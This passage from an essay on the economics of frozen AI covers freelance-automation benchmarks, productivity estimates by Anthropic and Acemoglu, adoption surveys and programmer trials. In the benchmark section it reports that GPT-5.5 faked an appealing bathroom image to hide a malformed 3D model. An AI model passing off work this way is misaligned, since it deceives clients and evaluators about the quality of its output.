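Reliability matters as much as the number of tasks, because it determines how much checking is necessary. A comment that Willison quotes uses the example of a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. It suggests that developers often have to improve reliability separately for each application, using different methods from those that make models more capable. This supports a middle position, that missing abilities limit use today but engineers could make up for some of them over several years without a better model.

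### Testing AI on whole freelance projects

Testing AI on complete commissions bears more directly on this disagreement than testing separate skills. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers on the platform Upwork. They include product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analyses. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work, and a professional's finished product. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were about 29 hours and $633.

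An AI agent receives the same brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

The best scores have risen very quickly:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
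|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, so the record depends heavily on one model. AI does best at sound effects, logos, reports, and finding and organising data, and worst at projects whose many files must fit together, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

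If AI progress had stopped in October 2025, a client could have handed one project in forty over to AI, compared with about two in five if it had stopped in November 2026. On this test, Patel's low opinion of the mid-2025 models looks right, and so does the view that AI can now be put to much more use.

The scores do not show how much of this gain was possible with a fixed model. In July, the Center for AI Safety, which runs the test with Scale AI, introduced new models and a stronger harness together. The harness gave each agent more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this review loop as especially useful but gives no scores without it. The choice of model evidently matters a great deal even when the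 harness is the same. With the Claude Code harness, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of the projects and Fable 5 completed 15.8%. Fable 5 had a cap of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 only $50, mainly because Fable 5 costs more per token.

An AI critic is also a poor replacement for a human one. The center built an automated judge and adjusted its strictness until it matched human evaluators on older models. On GPT-5.5, it accepted 17.9% of the projects, while people accepted 6.25%. If a firm had relied on this judge to decide what to send to clients, about two thirds of the work it sent would have been unacceptable. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom whose 3D model was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, and agents are still bad at that, which limits both the agents that do such work and the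 agents that check it.

### What a 41% success rate is worth to a client

Mazeika and colleagues also define "autoflation", the saving from using the cheapest successful method for each project:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(\text{cost}_{\text{human}},\ \text{cost}_{\text{AI}})}{\sum \text{cost}_{\text{human}}}$$

If the AI fails at a project, the formula sets the AI's cost to infinity and so uses the human price. It leaves out the cost of the failed attempt, which amounts to assuming that the client knows in advance where AI will succeed.

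Savings depend heavily on whether the client knows in advance which projects the AI can complete. Take a project at the average price of $633 and a model that succeeds 41.3% of the time for $150 an attempt, the cap for Fable 5 in July. A client who knows which projects will work saves about $199 per project on average (32%), while one who has to try the AI every time and hire a freelancer after each failure saves about $111 (18%). On a $200 project, the client who has to try every time loses $67 on average, but would gain $33 if attempts cost $50. Cheaper inference could therefore make the AI worth trying on the typical project with no improvement in the model, provided that checking the work costs less than this small gain.

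On METR's tasks, models succeed less often as the work takes people longer, but the center found no such decline on these projects, so clients can't improve their odds just by avoiding long ones. Models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. In a stall, firms would have years to learn which projects suit the models, and that alone would move them from the 18% saving towards the 32%.

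### From freelance projects to jobs

A freelance project leaves out much of what an employee does. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and work whose success can only be measured later, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded back-end programming because their evaluation platform couldn't display it easily. The final set of projects covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so a score of 41% on it does not mean AI can do 41% of remote work.

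The index is also a weak test of Patel's main argument because it uses the kind of projects in which learning on the job matters least. Every brief contains enough information to complete the work, and the freelancer who wrote it may have known little more about the client than the AI does. Even a perfect score would not show whether a model could replace an editor who has worked on the same podcast for three years.

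GDPval tests tasks smaller than a whole project. According to Mazeika and colleagues, it found models close to human level on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, while the best agent completed only 2.5% of their own projects. These results are compatible because one bad step can make a project fail, but an employee who gives AI single tasks can fix that step before continuing. GDPval therefore supports Mollick's view that skilled people will work with AI more than it supports Bricken's view that jobs will be automated.

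Epoch AI has tested models on work from inside one organisation. It gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch applied the standards it expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% on the scoring rubric, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In a later round that included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still no model met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

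Fable 5.2 thus leads the freelance index but falls short on the work of Epoch's staff. Patel's argument predicts this pattern, but 11 tasks at one research organisation can't establish it, and the models may have failed for reasons unrelated to learning on the job. The average score of 65% is also compatible with Mollick's view, because an employee given two-thirds of a good draft might finish it faster than starting from nothing. Epoch tested the models soon after their release, and a stall would give people years to build tools around them, so these scores are closer to a starting point for frozen models than to the most that firms could get out of them.

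## Estimates of the economic gain from AI that stops improving

How much an economy would gain from today's AI depends on how much of all paid work AI can speed up, and by how much, so success rates on freelance projects aren't enough to estimate it. Several economists have estimated both for AI at roughly its current ability. Their estimates of the ten-year gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to combined inputs of capital and labour, range from less than 1% to about 11%.

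### Hulten's theorem

Most of these estimates rely on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a task accounts for a small share of an economy's costs, making it cheaper can raise the productivity of the whole economy only a little. The gain is roughly the task's share of costs times the proportional saving, and the total gain is the sum over all tasks:

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \;\approx\; \sum_i s_i \, a_i$$

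Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is spending on task *i* divided by GDP, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the proportional fall in the task's cost. For work that people do, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the task's share of all wages times labour's share of national income, which is about 0.6 in the United States. The theorem assumes competitive markets and is accurate only for small cost savings.

Imagine an economy that produces nothing but home inspections. Visiting houses makes up 80% of its costs and writing reports 20%. AI makes reports 30% cheaper and, by planning better routes, makes visits 5% cheaper. The gain is

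$$0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 6\% + 4\% = 10\%$$

With larger savings, the productivity gain depends on how much more of the cheaper task people buy. Suppose AI makes reports 80% cheaper and does nothing for visits. If every inspection still needs exactly one report, total costs fall from 100 to 84, so productivity rises by 19%. Many studies measure savings in logarithms instead, so cutting a report to a fifth of its old cost counts as a saving of ln 5, or 1.61, rather than 0.80. The formula then gives 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.32, which is a 38% rise in productivity. That estimate is correct if clients respond by buying five times as much reporting, so that spending on reports stays the same, but it is too high if they still want one report per house.

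### Anthropic's estimate of November 2025

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, applied the theorem to 100,000 conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had spent with AI. The average task would have taken about 1.4 hours, and AI saved about 80% of the time. Savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

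Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation does. Claude estimated the share of their time that workers spend on each task, such as the 23% that programmers spend writing and maintaining code. Tamkin and McCrory weighted each occupation by its share of all US wages and assumed no saving on tasks that did not appear in the sample.

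Together, the savings would raise labour productivity, or output per hour worked, by about 18%. Spread over ten years, that is 1.8 percentage points a year, about the rate at which US productivity has grown since 2019. Multiplying by labour's 0.6 share of income gives a gain in total factor productivity (TFP) of about 1.1 points a year. Labour productivity rises by more than TFP because firms invest in more equipment when their workers become more productive.

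This is close to an estimate for frozen models. It assumes that Claude doesn't improve, that people don't get better at using it, and that the whole economy uses it for every task in the sample within ten years. If full adoption took twenty years instead, the gain would be 0.9 points a year. Either way, growth would return to its old rate after full adoption, because a fixed technology can raise the level of productivity only once.

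Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude saw only a title and a short description of each task, yet its rank correlation with the actual times was nearly as high as that of the developers' own forecasts (0.44 versus 0.50). The gap was wider on a measure that accounts for the tasks' lengths as well as their order, with 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for developers. The test covered only software, and only the time a task takes without AI. The estimated saving depends just as much on Claude's estimates of how long users spent with AI, which nobody checked.

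A larger problem is that the study leaves out work done after the conversation ends, including checking. An 80% saving cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes. If the user then spends 20 minutes checking and correcting the result, the task takes 38 minutes, and the natural logarithm of the speedup falls by nearly half, from 1.61 to 0.86. Randomised trials have usually found savings well below 80%, and a few have found none.

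People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. A teacher may ask for help with the lesson plan that suits AI best, but the calculation applies the time saved on that plan to all lesson planning. Some users would never have spent 90 minutes on the task without AI, so it has given them something extra but has not saved them 72 minutes.

### The revision of January 2026

Two months later, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations from its chat product and a million requests that customers' software sent to Claude through its programming interface (API). Before corrections, each sample again gave 1.8 points a year.

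The chat sample does not independently confirm the earlier result, because Anthropic chose a cut-off that reproduced it. The larger sample contained many rare tasks, and Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have given about 5 points a year. The result depends heavily on the cut-off because the method assumes that if some people use Claude for a task, everybody eventually will, and that they will all save as much time.

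Anthropic then corrected for failures by multiplying the saving on each task by Claude's success rate. On the API, that rate was around 60% for tasks under an hour and about 45% for tasks over five hours. The correction lowered the gain to 1.2 points a year for the chat sample and 1.0 for the API sample.

Anthropic's method counts a failed attempt as saving no time, although it can also waste time. Suppose each AI attempt at a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes, a third of attempts fail, and the user then does the whole task by hand. The average time is 18 + 30 = 48 minutes, a gain of 0.63 in natural logarithms, whereas Anthropic's method gives 1.07. Anthropic's figure would be right if workers gave Claude only the parts of a task it could do, like the client who knows in advance which freelance projects will succeed.

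A second correction accounts for bottlenecks. A teacher who plans lessons in half the time still spends the same hours in the classroom. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people do more of a task when it becomes cheaper. At an elasticity of 1, spending on the task doesn't change, as when the price of a report falls to a fifth and clients buy five times as many. At 0, a lower price doesn't lead clients to buy more reports, because every inspection needs exactly one.

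The gain falls to 0.8 points a year for chat and 0.6 for the API with an elasticity of 0.5 and the correction for failures. It rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points with an elasticity of 1.5 and no correction, because at that elasticity workers can shift towards whatever AI does best. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic working paper, also assumes 0.5 but notes that published estimates lie on both sides of 1. Bottlenecks like the teacher's seem common within a single job, so the lower figures are more plausible, at least until employers redesign the jobs.

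### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, used the same theorem and got a much smaller estimate. In the 2024 working paper version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over the decade.

He starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance. For a little under a quarter of those, he expects automation to be profitable, which leaves 4.6%. Two trials, one on writing and one on customer support, found savings that average 27% of labour costs. Since labour is only part of the cost of a task, the total cost falls by about 14.4%. The gain is then

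$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

For an economy the size of the United States, with a GDP of about $30 trillion, this is still worth around $200 billion a year.

The published version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) keeps this approach. Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66% may be too high because most of the evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), he expects AI to be harder to apply to complex tasks that depend on context. Patel similarly thinks that models struggle with whatever is specific to one workplace.

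### Why the two estimates differ so much

Over ten years, Anthropic's first estimate comes to a TFP gain of about 11%, roughly 17 times Acemoglu's. Four inputs account for the difference. The 11% share of tasks in the first row is inferred by dividing Anthropic's 18% gain in labour productivity by the gain of 1.61 per task. Because of rounding, the ratios multiply to slightly less than 17.

| Input | Acemoglu | Tamkin and McCrory | Ratio |
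|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI affects | 4.6% | About 11% | 2.4 |
| Labour saved on that work | 27% | About 80% | 3.0 |
| How the saving enters the formula | As a fraction, 0.27 | As a logarithm, 1.61 | 2.0 |
| Labour's share of costs | About 53% | 60% | 1.1 |

The share of work explains less of the gap than one might expect, though both figures are weakly supported. Acemoglu's profitability estimate comes from research on computer vision, not language models, and Anthropic's figure for the share of work depends on its cut-off for rare tasks.

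Using logarithms doubles Anthropic's figure. This choice is unrelated to how good AI is and is equivalent to assuming that people will buy much more of whatever AI makes cheap. If they didn't, Anthropic's first estimate would be closer to 5%, which is why its correction for bottlenecks has such a large effect.

The estimates differ most in the labour saved per task. Acemoglu relies on measured results from trials, but the models tested are now several generations old. Tamkin and McCrory cover a much newer model and far more kinds of work, but they rely on Claude's own estimates and leave out the time people spend checking its work.

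Better models do not seem to explain most of this difference. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) used an experiment with translators to estimate what the same two trials would have found with the largest models then available. On that estimate, the average saving rises from 27% to about 40%, which would raise Acemoglu's result to about 1%. This assumes that larger models help writers and support staff in the same proportion as translators. The models of 2026 are much more capable, so the saving today is probably higher than 40%, but only new trials could establish by how much.

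After both corrections, Anthropic's estimate falls to a TFP gain of 3.6% to 4.8% over the decade. That is still five to seven times Acemoglu's figure, but newer models and a larger share of tasks can more easily explain a gap of this size.

Dropping the assumption that AI stops improving makes a very large difference. A follow-up study of consultants, data analysts and managers, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), found that each year of progress in the best models cut the time a task takes by a further 8%. Projecting this forward gives an average productivity boost of about 175% on affected tasks over the decade. The study multiplies this by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57%:

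$$0.199 \times 1.75 \times 0.57 \approx 0.20$$

The result is about 30 times Acemoglu's, but better AI explains only part of the difference. The study also counts every task that AI could affect, including those that Acemoglu thinks would not be profitable to automate. If it counted only 4.6% of tasks, as he does, the gain would be under 5%.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic released a tool that lets users enter their own assumptions about AI and see what they would mean for the US economy. Korinek and colleagues built the model behind it. They split the share of work that AI affects into two parts, so that the theorem becomes

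$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \;\approx\; 0.6 \times m \times d \times a$$

where *m* is the share of all tasks that AI can affect, *d* is how often people actually use AI when one of those tasks comes up, and *a* is the gain each time, in logarithms. The paper describes three scenarios and attaches no probabilities to them. The gains are relative to an economy without AI.

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks affected (*m*) | Use on those tasks (*d*) | Gain per use (*a*) | TFP | GDP |
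|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | +0.7% | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | +3.1% | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | +13.4% | +32.4% |

In the modest scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI would have an economic impact "something like the internet's". By 2030, AI would have added about ten months' worth of ordinary growth to the economy, and unemployment would be 3.9% instead of 3.8%. GDP rises by more than total factor productivity, partly because firms invest in more capital. Some economists who reviewed the model thought this scenario understates effects already visible in the data.

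The modest scenario comes closest to a stall, because AI's gain per use stays at 0.30, or about 35% more output for the same labour. The share of tasks it affects still grows, from 14% in mid-2026 to 20% in 2030. But firms might reach 20% with existing models, because Korinek and colleagues took that figure from the low end of ratings published in 2024 of what language models could feasibly do. The other two scenarios assume that AI keeps improving.

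By 2030, however, people in the modest scenario still use AI only one time in five when it could help. In a long stall, use could keep growing for decades after that. The same formula gives a rough idea of where it would end. With 14% of tasks, full use and a gain of 0.30, TFP would rise by

$$0.6 \times 0.14 \times 1 \times 0.30 \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5%. With 20% of tasks and a gain of 0.45, the highest starting value in the three scenarios, it would rise by 5.4%. This calculation is only illustrative, but it gives a range similar to Anthropic's January figures after both corrections. The two are not fully independent, since both rely on records of what people use Claude for.

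Korinek and colleagues start from a gain per use of 0.30 to 0.45, about a quarter of the 1.6 in Anthropic's first study, though McCrory helped write both papers. They chose the lower values to reflect trials and the experience of leading firms, which is a good reason to prefer the lower estimates for frozen AI to the original 1.8 points a year.

### New products, reorganised work and the cost of adoption

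All these estimates start from a list of work that people already pay for. Hulten's formula gives no weight to a task that nobody pays for, however useful it becomes once AI makes it cheap. A town council that cannot afford to translate its minutes into ten languages might do so with AI for a few dollars, but the formula would not count the benefit. It would also leave out most of what a student gains from a free AI tutor at home, because GDP does not count unpaid household activity. The model by Korinek and colleagues does allow AI to create new tasks for workers, but these tasks only move income back to labour and do not add new kinds of output.

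Estimates based on a fixed list of tasks also omit the gains from redesigning work, which were the largest gains from electricity and computing, as Tamkin and McCrory point out. A home inspection firm might stop writing reports if clients could question an AI system about the photographs. Redesign would also make bottlenecks matter less, since employers could give the slow tasks and the fast ones to different people. For a stall that lasts decades, this omission is probably the most important one, and it makes the estimates too low.

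Users would also keep learning. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer tried more valuable tasks and succeeded more often. Some of this difference may reflect who signed up early rather than what they learned. But if practice explains any of it, the assumption that people never get better at using a fixed model is too pessimistic.

Critics of Acemoglu consider research the most serious gap in his estimate. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that he sets aside the most important ways AI could affect growth, and that even a shift towards research that uses more computing power could double productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues include research but find that it adds very little by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because physical work in laboratories remains a bottleneck and new ideas take decades to have their full effect.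 They call their figure a likely lower bound. The effect could be larger over a longer period, but the boost to research from a model that had stopped improving would be limited and would not keep growing.

Other omissions could make the estimates too high. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that Anthropic's model covers only how much the economy can produce and leaves out whether people can afford to buy it. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which can put others out of work. This matters much more in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, where unemployment hardly changes.

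Adoption costs reduce the gain in every scenario, but none of the estimates fully subtracts what firms spend to connect AI to their records, train staff and buy computing power. Acemoglu leaves out tasks that would not be profitable to automate, but for the remaining tasks he counts the whole labour saving found in the trials. A firm that spends $250,000 on new software and training to save $100,000 a year in wages would have a net saving of $750,000 over ten years, instead of $1 million. A stall would at least give the firm longer to recover the cost, as with the insurer's specialised model.

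## What slows the use of existing AI

American workers spent about 5% of their working hours using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, in August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. This share should keep rising during a stall in AI progress if it is low because organisations change slowly. But if it is low because models can't do most of the work, it will level off once people have found the tasks that models can do.

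### How factories took up electric motors

The best-known case of slow change is factories' switch from steam to electricity. A steam-powered factory had one engine, which drove the machines through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, owners built these factories on many floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Machines had to stand where a shaft could reach them, even if that meant moving materials back and forth between floors.

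New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet around 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach 50%, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later, they put a separate motor on each machine, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

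*The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation for the delay, which was that it didn't pay to replace plants that still worked. Suppose a steam plant costs $10,000 a year to run. An electric one would cost $8,000, but the owner would have to borrow $40,000 at 8% to build it. The $3,200 in interest brings the cost of the electric plant to $11,200 a year, so the owner keeps the steam plant. Once the steam plant wears out, a new plant of either kind costs $40,000, so electricity is $2,000 a year cheaper.

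The large gains from electrification came after the First World War, when American manufacturing productivity accelerated markedly. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes this acceleration to factories designed around electric power.

The history shows that a technology's use can grow for decades after its invention. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI progress stalled, because electricity became cheaper and motors improved during those decades. Nobody knows how far factories would have electrified with the equipment of 1900. Motors were also dependable, so an owner who rebuilt a factory around them knew what they would do. A firm that reorganises around a language model takes a bigger risk, because the model may fail at tasks that look just like the ones it can do.

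### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same history to AI. They separate invention, which produces new methods and abilities, from innovation, which turns them into products. Diffusion follows. In a set of slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption by individuals and a later period of adaptation. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

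A stall would stop only invention, so if most of the delay comes from the stages after invention, use could keep growing for many years. However, the stage at which a technology gets stuck does not show why it is stuck. If a law firm rejects a research tool because it makes up court cases, a survey will show slow diffusion, even though the underlying cause is a limit in the model's abilities.

### How far adoption has gone

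The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, asking each whether it used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which excluded a firm that used AI just for its accounts. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes to that question in September 2025. By February 2026, about 30% said yes to a broader version. Some of that increase must come from the change in wording, so the two series cannot be joined.

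Because of an executive order, the form has asked about "Super Intelligence" since 19 October 2026, with a note that this was formerly called AI. In the first survey with the new wording, the share of firms that did not know whether they used it rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share saying yes fell to 24.2%, then rose to 25.0% in the next survey. Figures from before and after the change need to be compared with care, although nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers.

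Ramp, a company that handles business spending, measures the share of its American customers that paid for an AI product in a given month. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* put the share at 45% in November 2025. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* puts it at 55.9% in September 2026, up 0.62 percentage points from August. It reached 56.8% in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

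*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function. The survey, published in August 2026, had 1,719 respondents from 97 countries, who answered in May and June.

The Real-Time Population Survey instead asks American adults aged 18 to 64 about their own use. This quarterly survey, described in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), supplies the data for Harvard's tracker. The share of working hours spent using AI was 5.7% in August 2025. It reached 6.3% in May 2026, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), but had fallen to 5.3% by August 2026.

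| Source | What it counts | Earlier reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026, before the new name) |
| Ramp and Kharazian | Ramp customers that paid for AI that month | 45% (November 2025) | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| McKinsey, through Benaich | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI somewhere | Not given | Nearly 90% (May–June 2026) |
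| Nordqvist and Harvard University | US workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.7% (November 2025) | 40.5% (August 2026) |
| Bick and colleagues and Harvard University | US working hours that involve generative AI | 5.7% (August 2025) | 5.3% (August 2026) |

### Why the figures differ

The Census figure gives every firm equal weight regardless of size, but large firms use AI more. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI, and those firms accounted for 32% of employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper.

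McKinsey's sample, by contrast, leans toward large organisations. Benaich notes that 36% of its respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, where at least one department is likely to use AI. Ramp's customers are not typical of American business either. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) compared its own estimate of 50.4% for March with a government estimate of 18.9%. Ramp's estimate excludes free tools and anything a customer buys through another provider, but it includes subscriptions that nobody uses.

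Surveys of workers can also find use that managers don't know about. The European Central Bank found that the share of euro-area workers using AI on the job rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds* (2026). Asking about daily use gives a much lower number. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports that in a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries, fewer than 10% used generative AI for work every day, although 60% to 75% of adults in most of the larger economies used it at least occasionally.

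Most of these numbers therefore measure how many people or firms have started using AI. The share of working hours spent using AI is a better measure of how much room remains for further use, and it has barely moved in a year. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but on average for only 1.5 hours a week.

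### Why the curve so far cannot identify a ceiling

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join. A common formula for it is

$$\text{share}(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the speed of spread and *t*<sub>0</sub> is the date when use reaches half of *K*. Missing abilities would make *K* low. Slow organisations would make *r* low but leave *K* high.

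Early data fit very different ceilings on AI use almost equally well. To illustrate this, the table below extends the Census figures from November 2025 and early October 2026 under two assumed ceilings. It is not a forecast, and models were improving throughout that period.

| Assumed ceiling | October 2027 | October 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of firms | 35% | 80% |
| 40% of firms | 31% | 40% |

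After a year, the two curves differ by less than four percentage points, a gap that a change in the wording of the survey question could easily hide. After five years, one curve shows twice as many users as the other. Adoption growth alone won't settle the dispute for some time, so data on who uses AI, when they start and what they use it for is better evidence.

### Signs that organisations are the bottleneck

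People doing nearly the same work use AI to very different degrees. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2026) matched the survey to detailed occupations and tasks and called adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of tasks. Two payroll clerks can usually buy access to the same models, so limits in what the models can do don't easily explain why one clerk uses AI and the other doesn't, though some non-users may have tried it and found that it did not help.

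Firms have also predicted their own adoption fairly accurately. In the Census survey of late 2025 and early 2026, they expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and by July it was 21.8%. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match in early 2025. Developers released several much better models in the first half of 2026, and firms could not have known exactly what those models would do. If firms had been waiting for abilities that these models added, their predictions should have been less accurate. They may have expected better models, but it seems more likely that they were following their own schedules.

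The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) listed the obstacles to firms' use of AI as a lack of finance, infrastructure and specialised skills, implementation costs, legal uncertainty, and difficulty connecting AI to existing systems, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Firms could reduce most of these obstacles without a better model. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had attended the bank's training programme. Of these owners, 86% used AI, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

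Firms that reorganise bear the costs before they see the financial gains. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* describes research on manufacturers whose productivity fell when they adopted AI and rose only later, a pattern economists call a J-curve. This could partly explain why nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. But we would also expect these answers if AI couldn't do much for most firms.

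### Signs that missing abilities are the bottleneck

AI use is heaviest where models are strongest. Euro-area workers who use AI to write or fix code report saving almost eight hours a week, compared with a median of three hours for all users. Writing text and looking up information are much more common uses but save less time. Among Ramp's customers, engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

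A few firms also spend far more on AI than the rest. The top 1% of Ramp's customers spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, about 625 times as much as the median firm, which spends $16.32. Most of the top spenders are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies, which may have more work that AI can do. A chain of dental clinics, for example, would not increase its use of AI 625-fold by copying them. The gap may therefore represent less unused capacity than the enormous amount Mollick would see in it.

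The timing of adoption also gives some support to this side. The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI stopped rising in November 2025. Ramp linked the earlier rise to a large improvement in what models could do, and wrote that the effect had faded. The share began rising again over the winter, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. This conflicts somewhat with the Census evidence that firms follow their own plans. Ramp's customers may react faster to new models because more of them are technology companies.

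The share of working hours involving AI is harder to interpret. It stayed flat between August 2025 and August 2026, while models' scores on difficult tests rose enormously. If weak models had been the main obstacle, use should have grown. Patel could answer that none of the new models learned on the job, so they still lacked the ability that matters to most employers. Better models may also finish the same work in fewer hours, which would lower this measure even as people delegated more. The survey also varies by chance from quarter to quarter, so the drop since May might not be real.

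Recent growth in customer support suggests that AI use can spread without better models. Customer support rose from 0.8% of classified AI spending among Ramp's customers in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks this work is better suited to cheaper, faster models than to the most capable ones. If he is right, companies could still extend AI to new departments even if models stopped improving. He also warns that this growth may not make up for slower spending by engineers.

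### What happens when programmers use AI

Studies of programmers can separate the two explanations somewhat better, because they measure work instead of relying on self-reports. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from early 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%.

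The developers could use AI as much or as little as they liked, with no employer or approval process to restrict them, so the result is mainly evidence about the abilities of those models. The developers knew their large projects, and the unwritten standards for changing them, much better than the AI did, and they rejected more than half of what it generated. Some had little practice with Cursor, so more experience could have reduced the slowdown. The trial was also small and involved people working on unusually familiar code, so it does not show that AI slowed programmers in general.

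METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and either declined to take part or left out the tasks where they expected it to help most.

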